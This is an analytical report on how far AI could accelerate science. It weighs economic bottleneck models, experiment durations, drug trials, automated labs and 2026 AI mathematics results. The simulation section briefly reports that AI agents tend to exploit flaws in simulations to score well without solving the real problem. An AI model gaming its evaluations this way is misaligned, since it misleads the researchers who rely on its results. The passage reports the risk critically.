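The two versions give very different answers, mostly because of spending whose purpose is unclear from the data. In pharmaceuticals, the "other" category alone is 21% of the total. Some of that money may pay for thinking that AI could do.

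Even the lower ceilings could be too high, because they assume AI could replace every employee. Some employees are technicians who handle samples or engineers who assemble prototypes, and software cannot do those jobs without robots. The figures also leave out research that one company pays another to do, which matters for drug makers that outsource trials. Waiting years for a result can cost very little, so shares of spending are a poor guide to how long experiments take.

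Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who found that people continued to do a large share of the important tasks in particle physics even as computing radically improved key ones. Jones adds that new tools can create new tasks for people.

### How strongly do weak links bind?

All of these ceilings depend on θ. The following table shows, for different values of θ, how much the overall research input increases when the amount of thinking rises 1,000-fold, and the limit as thinking becomes infinite. It assumes that equipment is fixed and accounts for a third of spending, and it excludes any loss from crowding (own calculations).

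| θ | Elasticity of substitution | Gain from 1,000 times as much thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 12 | 16 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 243 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | none |

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the last row's form to add physical inputs to their growth equation. They raise thinking to the power 0.7 and physical inputs to the power 0.3, because labour makes up about 70% of research spending. Scarce equipment then slows progress but never stops the acceleration. If thinking grows 5-fold a year and equipment grows 4%, the long-run pace is about 29, compared with 41 when equipment does not matter. At any θ below 0, the same growth rates eventually bring the pace back to 1, because the slower input ends up limiting progress (own calculations). Whether θ is exactly 0 or slightly below hardly affects the early years,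 but it determines the long-run pace.

Jones's preferred value of −1 comes mainly from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it was below 0 in all of them, with a median of about −1. But their estimates came from differences in the people working on each project, and Jones argues that the same principles apply to machines. That is a large step, because a weak colleague holding back a strong one is different from a shortage of microscopes holding back a million AI researchers. The study is good evidence that research has weak links, but much weaker evidence about how well thinking can replace equipment.

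He also argues that failure at any one task can ruin the result, just as a rocket with no engine does not fly, however good its other parts are. If so, θ cannot be above 0. This rules out the ordinary average but not the geometric mean, which also becomes zero when one of its inputs does. The argument therefore gives no reason to choose between Jones's value and the one MacAskill and Moorhouse use.

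### What earlier tools did to whole fields

Jones argues more directly from history, pointing to tools that greatly improved one part of research without making a whole field's progress explode. Telescopes and microscopes vastly improved human eyesight, and a computer takes about a minute to do regression calculations that would take him a lifetime by hand. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, greatly advanced one important part of drug design. In a talk transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), he adds that the amount of computation a dollar buys has risen by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while total factor productivity has only tripled.

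The economy-wide comparison is less decisive than it looks, because even at θ = 0, a 10^17-fold improvement in a tool that accounts for just under 3% of spending would only triple output. The examples from research are stronger evidence because the tools were central to their fields. If calculation made up 10% of a field's spending, the same improvement would have sped up the field about 50-fold at θ = 0, but at most 1.23-fold at θ = −1 (own calculations). Economists' understanding of the economy has not sped up by anything like 50-fold, although Jones concedes that nobody knows quite how to measure it.

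If discoveries were getting harder at the same time, better instruments may have prevented a slowdown, and part of their benefit could be hidden. But it would take a remarkable coincidence for the rising difficulty to cancel a 50-fold gain in field after field.

The bigger difficulty is that these tools left most of the thinking to people. An economist with a fast computer still has to find a good question, a suitable dataset and a convincing method. The history shows that improving a narrow set of tasks does not speed up a field very much, as Jones's model predicts. It tells us less about AI that could do nearly all of the thinking, because in many fields human thinking was the weak link. For such AI, the history is mainly evidence about the physical tasks, where the important question is how large a share of research they make up.

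### Reorganising research around cheap thinking

Laboratories today are organised around the high cost of skilled people. If AI made thinking almost free, researchers could plan each experiment far more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and get more information from each result. They would then learn more from the same equipment, and θ would in effect be closer to 0.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this argument to AI research, where the scarce input is computing power for experiments. Economic estimates of θ, mostly for substitution between labour and machinery in ordinary production, range from about −1.2 to −0.15. With θ in this range, if half of the work depends on a fixed supply of computing power, unlimited thinking could speed up AI progress by at most 2 to 100 times. A well-known estimate for US manufacturing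 is close to −0.4, which gives a limit of about 6 times.

Forethought thinks the true value for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, partly because estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 0. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because businesses cannot make good use of many extra workers straight away, but over time they invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI might make this adjustment in days or weeks, but this is speculative, particularly outside computing, where a new method may require new buildings and instruments.

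Another objection is that economists typically estimate θ from data in which the ratio of labour to machinery varies by about a factor of two, whereas forecasts about AI involve changes of a thousandfold or more. Nobody has tested the formula over that range. This weakens confidence in any particular ceiling, and equally in the assumption that there is none.

The estimates also describe the effect of adding researchers, not of making them smarter. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. If that is right, the highest maximum speed-ups in the economic estimates are more believable than the lowest. But the survey reports only eight people's guesses about their own profession. Forethought relies on a similar judgment when it calls a maximum speed-up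 below 10 implausible.

One of its arguments applies only to AI research. When AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given quality, so progress increases the supply of the scarce input. A better theory of cancer does not double the number of mice, though it may reduce how many a laboratory needs.

### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how easily computing power and researchers can substitute for each other. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, the two must be fairly easy to substitute.

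Their main calculation gives an elasticity of 2.58, so thinking could readily replace computing power and there would be no ceiling. They then repeated it with a different input, the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models had grown so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computation got cheaper. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

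Both results rest on only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing at most of the companies, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a 2024 press report about OpenAI. This assumption forces the number of large experiments to stay constant, and they warn that it could make the second result badly wrong.

History gives some reason to doubt that result. Forethought notes that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. If the elasticity were zero, no number of extra researchers could have made up for the lost experiments. The elasticity could still be somewhat below 1, which would also produce a ceiling.

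AI research has other scarce inputs besides large experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data, and computing power for training models and for running them. A shortage of any of these could weaken the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, even though nearly all of the work happens on computers.

The set of tasks that AI cannot do may shrink, however. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, the share of tasks that only people can do falls by a fixed percentage with each 1% improvement in AI technology. In Jones's formula, halving the unimproved share quadruples the ceiling. If AI halved that share every year, the growth equation would support a long-run pace of about 35 for as long as the halving continued (own calculation). But Tadepalli's model covers only AI replacing human thinking and leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Software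 alone cannot shrink the unimproved share below the part that is physical work. If that part is a third of spending, as in Jones's example, the ceiling stops rising at 9 unless laboratories get more equipment or learn to need less of it.

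## Can experiments be run in parallel, shortened or replaced by simulation?

No budget makes laboratory mice age faster, so the time that experiments take needs its own calculation, separate from their cost.

Researchers mostly work in rounds. They think of something to try, build whatever the test requires, observe the result and start again with what they have learned. For a whole programme,

total time = number of rounds × (thinking + building + observing)

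Suppose a hypothetical research programme lasts 20 years and consists of 40 six-month rounds, each with two months of thinking, one of building and three of observing. If AI makes the thinking instant, each round still takes four months and the programme takes a little over 13 years. At a pace of 100 years of progress per year, the programme would have to finish in about 73 days, which is less than one shortened round. Fitting in all 40 rounds would leave less than two days for each.

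Running more experiments at once produces more information in each round but does not shorten the round. If a test takes three months, a laboratory waits three months for the result whether it tests one compound or 1,000. Engineers use the term "serial time" for the time taken by steps that must happen one after another, and adding people and machines does not directly reduce it.

Running more tests at once can reduce the number of rounds needed if researchers know the options in advance. Suppose they want the best of a million possible settings for a machine, and each test shows whether the best setting is higher or lower. They need 20 rounds if they run one test per round, halving the range each time, but only two if they run 1,000 tests per round (own calculation). Running more tests at once doesn't help when researchers need the result of one experiment to know what to ask next. For example,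 they couldn't have compared designs for CRISPR gene editors before learning how CRISPR finds its target.

Many single steps also take longer than the 73 days available to the whole programme.

| Process | Usual time | Time if 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Making a wafer of leading-edge chips | 14–20 weeks | 24–34 hours |
| Long-term toxicity test in rodents | 6 months | under 2 days |
| Treating one patient in a year-long drug trial | 52 weeks | under 4 days |
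| Cancer-risk test in rats | 2 years | about a week |
| Lifespan study in mice | about 3 years | 11 days |

The animal tests have to run for a long time because a one-week study cannot show what two years of exposure does.

Chips are slow to make mainly because a wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes them, can go through 1,400 process steps. The US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that an advanced wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks and a finished, packaged chip up to 26 weeks, according to the engineering website EmbeddedRelated. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts fabrication at about three months for 5-nanometre chips and much longer for the 3-nanometre generation that followed. According to *From Latency to Reaction* (2025), by the industry's trade association, SEMI, fabrication times have grown by 14.8% a year since 2020, enough to double them in five years.

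But wafers spend most of that time queueing, because manufacturers keep their expensive machines as busy as possible. A factory that sometimes left machines idle could, in principle, finish a wafer in less than half the time, though it would make fewer chips. Even at 7 to 10 weeks, a designer who needed to test one chip before correcting the next would get only one attempt in 73 days.

### What intelligence cannot speed up

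Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
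- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and misplaced fears hold back technologies that work, and he gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a computer needs a minimum amount of energy for each bit it erases.

Amodei expects AI to find ways round most of these limits over time, for example by inventing a cell test that replaces an animal test, and treats only physical laws as absolute. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects that he still gives the limits too much weight, since nobody can be confident that a particular bottleneck can't be shortened or avoided. That is true, but finding a way round a bottleneck takes its own rounds of research. Before a cell test can replace an animal test, someone has to check that the two agree, and the first check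 takes as long as the animal test.

Human constraints are different because institutions could remove many of them without any new science. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists the ones that slow biomedical research. Even if AI reads the literature in minutes, a successful grant application still takes 12 to 18 months, and approvals for work on people, animals or protected genetic data still take many months more.

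### A drug with no thinking time

Developing a new drug takes about 16 years, and the length of each stage is unusually well documented. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives an average of 4.5 years for discovery, the search for a suitable molecule, and one year for the laboratory and animal tests that follow. Trials in people then mainly check safety in a small group (Phase 1), look for the right dose and for signs that the drug works (Phase 2), and compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group (Phase 3). *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years for these phases in 2011–2020, plus 1.3 years for the regulatory process.

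Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that clinical development of drugs lengthened from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025, based on figures from IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months per trial, up from 14.9. In IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025), the gaps between trials total 17 months per drug, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that they then grew by three months.

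The following table shows how much time drug development would still take if AI removed all the thinking time, and how much it would take if companies could also enrol every patient at once. As a generous assumption, thinking time includes the regulator's review, the gaps between trials and all of discovery, although much of discovery is laboratory work. The figures come from different sets of drugs, so the results are rough (own calculations).

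| What no longer takes any time | Time left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 years | 1 |
| Discovery, gaps between trials, regulatory review | 8.5 years | 1.9 |
| Enrolling patients as well | 4.5 years | 3.6 |

A pace of 100 would allow 58 days. Most of the remaining four and a half years goes to testing the drug in animals, giving it to patients and waiting to see what happens to them.

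Regulatory delays have already fallen a great deal. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* gives a median review time of 26.6 months before a 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees, which it used to hire more reviewers. In 2012–2022 the median was 9.9 months, so even an instant decision would typically save less than a year.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, it took 18 months to get from choosing the protein to a candidate drug. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives three to five years as the usual time.

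The later stages have gone at an ordinary speed. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said of the period after discovery, "You're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), the company announced the first dose of the Phase 3 trial, and the lead investigator expected approval to take three to four years if all went well. Proffitt reports that the company's July timetable allows four years.

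| Step | Planned end | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol 320 patients | November 2028 | 26 |
| Treat the last patient for 52 weeks | November 2029 | 12 |
| Produce first results | December 2029 | 1 |
| Prepare the application | March 2030 | 3 |
| Regulatory review | September 2030 | 6 |

If AI made the last three steps instant, 38 of the 48 months would remain. Adding hospitals would save more time. Insilico expects to need about 50 sites, so each would enrol roughly one patient every four months. With 200 sites recruiting at that rate, enrolment would take six and a half months. Even with unlimited sites and no paperwork, the trial would take 12 months because of the treatment period. That would be four times as fast as planned, whereas a hundredfold speed-up would require the whole trial to finish in about two weeks (own calculations).

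Insilico identified the protein at the end of 2019, so the drug would reach approval after nearly 11 years. If discovery had taken the usual three to five years, the total would have been about 12 to 14 years. AI has therefore made discovery two to three times as fast, but the whole programme only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast (own calculation).

### Overlapping the stages

The COVID-19 vaccines took much less time. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the American company Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose in March. US regulators authorised Moderna's vaccine for emergency use in December, nine months after that first dose and eleven months after the genome was published. They also authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech that month.

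Much of the time saved came from starting each stage before the previous one had finished. Three four-month stages take a year in sequence. If each starts a month after the one before, all three finish within six months, though each still takes four. Pfizer and BioNTech combined several trial phases under a single plan. Manufacturers prepared to make hundreds of millions of doses while the trials were still running, and regulators in several countries reviewed the data as they arrived.

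When stages overlap, a failure in an early one wastes the money already spent on later ones. Governments took on much of this risk by ordering doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Researchers had also spent years studying the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS, so they already knew which protein a vaccine should copy and how to hold it in the right shape.

Amodei thinks regulators should have approved the vaccines in about two months, which is close to the 58 days that a pace of 100 would allow. But Moderna gave its two doses four weeks apart and started counting infections two weeks after the second. Two months would have left less than three weeks to see whether vaccinated people fell ill less often. Regulators would have had to rely mostly on blood tests showing an immune response.

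Amodei's main forecast doesn't require development to be that fast. He thinks medicine could be transformed in five to ten years even if each drug takes about a year, provided that many programmes run in parallel and each idea needs only "a few tries". The longest chain of discoveries that depend on one another sets the minimum time. If a century of ordinary medical progress contains a chain of five discoveries, and each needs a one-year human trial before the next can begin, that progress would take at least five years. Fitting it into one year would mean completing each step in about ten weeks (own calculation). Amodei believes that many of biology's most important discoveries, perhaps most, are independent, but nobody has measured how long the chains are.

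### Fewer and better-chosen experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if experiments limit progress, it would be worthwhile to devote the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the most useful ones and analysing their results. This could remove many rounds of testing. If one candidate in ten works and researchers test one at a time, they need ten rounds on average to find one that works. If AI picks candidates that work half the time, they need two. Perfect choices would still require one round, so better selection could make this search at most ten times faster.

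MacAskill and Moorhouse raise their estimate of the growth in research effort needed for a century of progress in a decade from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. A single multiplier is a poor way to represent serial time, because extra effort can make up for badly chosen experiments but not for a year of waiting.

Results from drug trials are mixed. Roland (2026) reports in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* that 75% of AI-enabled drug programmes at small companies passed Phase 1, substantially more than at comparable companies without AI. In Phase 2 they did no better than their peers. Most of these programmes used AI to design a molecule against a biological target that people had already chosen. That would explain the results, since a well-designed molecule can be safe but still fail because blocking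 its target does not help patients. The sample is small, and Roland finds no effect on overall speed.

Choosing patients well may help more. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* reports a median clinical phase of 58.8 months for cancer drugs developed for selected patients, such as those whose tumours carry a particular mutation, and 93.5 months for other cancer drugs. Part of the difference may arise because the drugs for selected patients work better. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs only a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work.

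Very fast cases remain rare. In *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*, a study of drugs for rare diseases, the median time from first trial to application for approval was 7.2 years, though adagrasib took only 2.9. Selecting patients narrowly also makes them harder to find. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that if AI produces increasingly personalised treatments, trials will have to recruit from ever smaller groups.

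Researchers can also shorten an experiment by measuring an early sign of the outcome. In a 71-patient Phase 2 trial of rentosertib, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). If regulators accepted 12-week results, researchers could cut the treatment period of the final trial by three-quarters, but they would not know whether the benefit lasts.

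Early signs can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. In a later, large trial that measured deaths, more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo. Amodei thinks a reliable early measure of ageing could be the most important requirement for extending human life. To prove that such a measure is reliable, researchers would have to compare it at least once with how long people live.

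### Many experiments at once

Researchers waiting for rare events can get results sooner by observing more subjects. Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine trial enrolled more than 43,000 people, and its main result came from 170 infections. With a tenth as many people and the same infection rate, collecting 170 infections would have taken ten times as long. The virus's fast spread also shortened the trial.

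Adding patients does not shorten an experiment that has to follow a slow change in each person. If Insilico enrolled 32,000 people instead of 320, it would measure the effect of rentosertib more precisely, but each patient would still need 52 weeks of treatment.

Testing many candidates in parallel can also make up for choosing them poorly. If one candidate in ten works, testing 22 at once gives a 90% chance that at least one succeeds in the first round, and testing 44 gives a 99% chance (own calculation, assuming candidates succeed or fail independently). This is often affordable in early laboratory work. In medicine, it would mean paying for dozens of trials and finding patients for all of them. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the number of volunteers is limited and that trouble recruiting them already delays trials or ends them early.

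Since the late twentieth century, drug companies have used machines to screen very large collections of molecules, with disappointing results. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, a trend that Tomašev and colleagues cite as Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Higher costs don't necessarily mean longer delays, and screening may have kept costs from rising even faster. But faster screening did not speed up clinical trials, which are a large part of the cost.

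Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a newer example, the drug company Recursion's robotic laboratory, which can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, mostly by photographing cells after treating them. So far the company has taken several drug candidates into human trials. In the same article, Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for scientific reasoning, argues that most Nobel-level discoveries are limited by intelligence rather than by the number of experiments. His company has a commercial interest in that view, but the modest number of drug candidates from so many experiments fits his argument.

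### Automated laboratories

Robots speed up the building and handling in each round of experiments, and they work at night. The clearest success so far comes from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In 2026 they connected an AI agent to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory and asked it to make proteins more cheaply. Scientific American reports that the agent ran more than 36,000 different reactions over several rounds and cut production costs to 40% below a published benchmark. The task suited automation because the method doesn't use living cells, which take time to grow, and because the laboratory could measure the outcome directly.

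Capable, a San Francisco start-up, has shortened rounds that do involve living things. Blekhman reports that its laboratory can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. At that speed, the invented programme of 40 rounds would take 40 days, about a month less than the 73 available. AI drug design is only one of the laboratory's six parts. Capable saved the rest of the time by building its own animal facility, getting experimental plans approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. Blekhman takes this as evidence against large speed-ups from AI alone, though it also shows how much of the usual waiting is avoidable. A 24-hour test can show whether a drug reaches its target in a mouse, but not what the drug does after a year.

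The A-Lab in Berkeley is a reason to be cautious about automated results. The University of California and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory run it under the materials scientist Gerbrand Ceder. The lab's robots mix powders, bake them and identify the products with X-rays, and an AI agent uses each result to choose the next recipe. In 2023, Ceder's team reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted, in 17 days.

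The chemists Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They argued that its software had misinterpreted the X-ray patterns. Many of the claimed discoveries looked like known materials in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal, whereas the predictions had given each element its own position. Ceder's team later corrected the paper. The robots had produced the samples in 17 days, but outside experts took much longer to check what the samples were.

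The A-Lab now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American. People still set the direction, improve the machines and decide what to test next. When a rack jams at night, work stops until a graduate student logs in remotely and tries to fix it. Researchers currently know only what went into a reaction and what came out. The team is installing a furnace that will monitor each reaction as it happens, which should let them learn more from every round.

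A hundredfold gain in lab work does not make materials research as a whole a hundred times faster, because a new battery material must still survive years of charging and discharging, and manufacturers must learn to make it. Michael Witherell, the director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, says the goal is to show that AI can double the pace of science. Lila Sciences puts the cost of developing one experimental cancer therapy at about 1% of what the leading effort spent, but this figure comes from the company's own case study and measures cost, not time. The drug maker Roche says AI helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25% faster.

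### Simulation

A good enough simulation would remove the need to build and observe a physical experiment. AlphaFold comes close to this for measuring the shapes of proteins. Finding one protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years, and AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the same work would have taken millions of researcher-years with laboratory methods. They expect simulations to replace many physical experiments in other fields too, including materials science, robotics and the study of how drugs move through the body.

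Replacing experiments with simulation is difficult in materials science. Software can now predict millions of possible crystals, but someone has to make each one to find out whether it exists and what it does. Schoop and Palgrave's criticism of the A-Lab applies to the predictions as well as the robots. The calculations assumed perfectly ordered crystals, but real materials are often disordered. Running the same calculations on a faster computer would have produced more predictions with the same error.

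Powerful AI could make such errors worse. Tomašev and colleagues note that AI agents are particularly good at finding flaws in a simulation that let them score well without solving the real problem. An agent that searches a billion designs for the strongest simulated alloy may well choose one that seems strong only because the simulation is wrong. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations to discard poor ideas before physical tests, but not to replace those tests. Old data can't fully replace experiments either. Hospital records can show that patients who took a drug lived longer, but researchers can't tell whether the drug was the reason without further assumptions about who received it.

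Simulation therefore works best where the underlying rules are well known or researchers already have many reliable measurements. AlphaFold learned from many thousands of protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment over several decades. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute in Berkeley, told Scientific American that he wants to collect data of the same quality on human disease, but worries that researchers will train AI on existing data because it is cheaper. For diseases that develop over years, the missing data include what happens to patients over those years, so the first reliable simulation would have to wait until those data are collected.

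## Where has AI sped up research so far, and has technology followed?

If automated thinking speeds up research, the effect should appear first in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many have been solved. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. The most famous problem solved was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November with the company's internal Claude models.

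Mathematicians solved fewer than 32 of these problems in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, or less than 0.94 a year. The recent rate is 64 a year, so on this one count

pace = 64 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 68

Because 0.94 is an upper limit, 68 is a lower limit. A different baseline gives a similar answer. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* uses conjectures on Wikipedia to estimate that mathematicians resolve half of all notable conjectures within about 100 years, though it warns that several biases probably distort the figure. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve one problem from a list of 100 about every 17 months, and 32 in six months is roughly 90 times as fast (own calculation).

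The choice of period matters, however, because the six months coincide with the wave. If no other problem on the list had been solved in the preceding half-year, the pace over the full year would be 34. The recent rate is 16 times as high as in the best earlier year.

### What AI solved

On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open math problems it had given its model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Of the 372, 63% were fully solved and 27% were settled in special cases. The full solutions cover about 6% of the problems the model tried. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI has withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

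The results cover 90 of the 500 problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking based on AI models' ratings of each problem's importance. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Even at the higher figure, all 372 would have cost less than $400,000, not counting failed attempts.

Counterexamples, where a fast search can replace insight, are a minority of AI's results. Leech and colleagues count 78 among the 372 results, or 21%. djbinder finds a similar share for AI among the 300 most-discussed problems, and a slightly higher share, about a quarter, for human results over the past decade.

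Some of the proofs apply known methods to distant fields. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a trick he had used several times, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". This fits Amodei's argument that many discoveries only require someone to notice that they are possible. It also suggests that part of the 2026 wave could be a one-time gain from trying every known method on every known problem.

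### Is mathematics running out of ready problems?

The programmer Simon Willison quotes a warning on his blog that people are mining good, fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Suppose AI keeps solving 32% of the remaining problems every six months and nobody adds new ones. For every 100 problems at the start, AI would solve 32 in the first half-year, then 22, 15 and 10. The pace would fall by about 69% by the end of the second year, even though AI had become no worse at mathematics (own calculation). The remaining problems are probably harder, which would make the pace fall faster, while better AI would raise it.

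The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 problems for AI agents to attempt, but many are obscure conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, and solving them all might change mathematics less than solving one good problem. A famous problem usually becomes famous because people spend decades finding out that it connects to other things. AI may speed up that work too, but a count of solved problems does not measure it, because the count covers only questions that somebody has already asked.

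A list of solved problems also omits new concepts, and mathematicians disagree about how much of their subject consists of proofs. In *Open problems, open mathematics*, Auffinger (2026) sees the purpose of the field as asking questions and understanding the answers. He expects AI to help with both, but he worries that mathematicians will cooperate less once proofs are easy to produce. Some colleagues have told him that they will no longer post papers online before publication, and trainees have rushed out papers for fear that someone else would quickly complete a strategy already outlined in earlier work. Mathematicians could then duplicate each other's work more often, which is the loss that λ measures in the growth equation.

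### From theorems to products

Theoretical computer science is the part of mathematics closest to practical use, because its results are often algorithms that a company could, in principle, start using the next day. On November 24, OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One solution gives a better guarantee for linear programming, the method that airlines use to schedule crews and refineries use to plan production. The number of arithmetic steps the new algorithm needs depends only on the size of the problem, not on how many digits the numbers in it have.

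The new algorithm will probably change little for airlines. Their software has solved such problems quickly for decades using methods with weaker guarantees, because the inputs that slow those methods down almost never occur in practice. A guarantee is worth having, but the new algorithm would save an airline money only if it also ran faster on ordinary schedules.

The minimum spanning tree problem is to connect every point in a network using links with the smallest total length, cost or other measure. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that solves it without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network even in the worst case. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades, but since 2000 they have had one that comes within a factor of five of that target for any network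 that could physically exist. The new proof therefore closes an important gap in the theory but offers very little room for faster software.

One result in OpenAI's October release could have a much larger effect. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the website of the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, one paper shows how to multiply two n × n tables of numbers in about n^(9/4) steps, whereas the method taught in school takes n^3. For tables with 10,000 rows, that would be a thousand times fewer steps, and multiplying such tables is most of what AI chips do. But the formula leaves out a constant multiplier, which was so large in earlier record-setting algorithms that they would beat simpler methods only on tables too large for any computer to store. If the same is true of the new algorithm, it will not speed up AI chips.

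Results reach products sooner when researchers search directly for something more efficient. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among AI's achievements improvements to the circuits of production chips and faster methods for multiplying tables of numbers. These are smaller discoveries than a famous theorem, but people could use them immediately.

Physics has a similar gap between solving a problem and learning something engineers can use. Anthropic's models completed a very long calculation in quantum field theory, the theory of elementary particles. A blogger on Planet Musings calls it a significant accomplishment that surprised the experts, but knows of no fundamental new insight into physics that follows from it alone. OpenAI's model proved that solutions of one version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite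 time. The same blogger points out that the proof did not amount to understanding turbulence, and an aircraft designer who wants to reduce drag still needs simulations and wind tunnels.

Mathematics can matter a great deal to other fields, though usually less directly. Auffinger mentions that knot theory turned out decades ago to explain how enzymes untangle DNA, and that biologists now use methods from geometry and probability every day to interpret data on individual cells. He says many of the questions biologists bring him need new mathematics. AI could make that mathematics available sooner, but the biologists would still have to collect the data.

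### AI research

AI research needs experiments too, but they run on computers, so software agents can do much more of the work themselves. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Their success depended heavily on the type of task.

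The table's last column shows how much faster people would finish each group of tasks if the successes took none of their time and the failures took as long as usual (own calculations, using Amdahl's law).

| Tasks given to agents | Success without help | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours of human work, March | 23% | 1.3 |
| 2–4 hours, October | 46% | 1.9 |
| 4–8 hours, March | 13% | 1.1 |
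| 4–8 hours, October | 35% | 1.5 |
| Monitoring training runs, August–October | 79% | 4.8 |
| Writing code to run and serve models, August–October | 25% | 1.3 |

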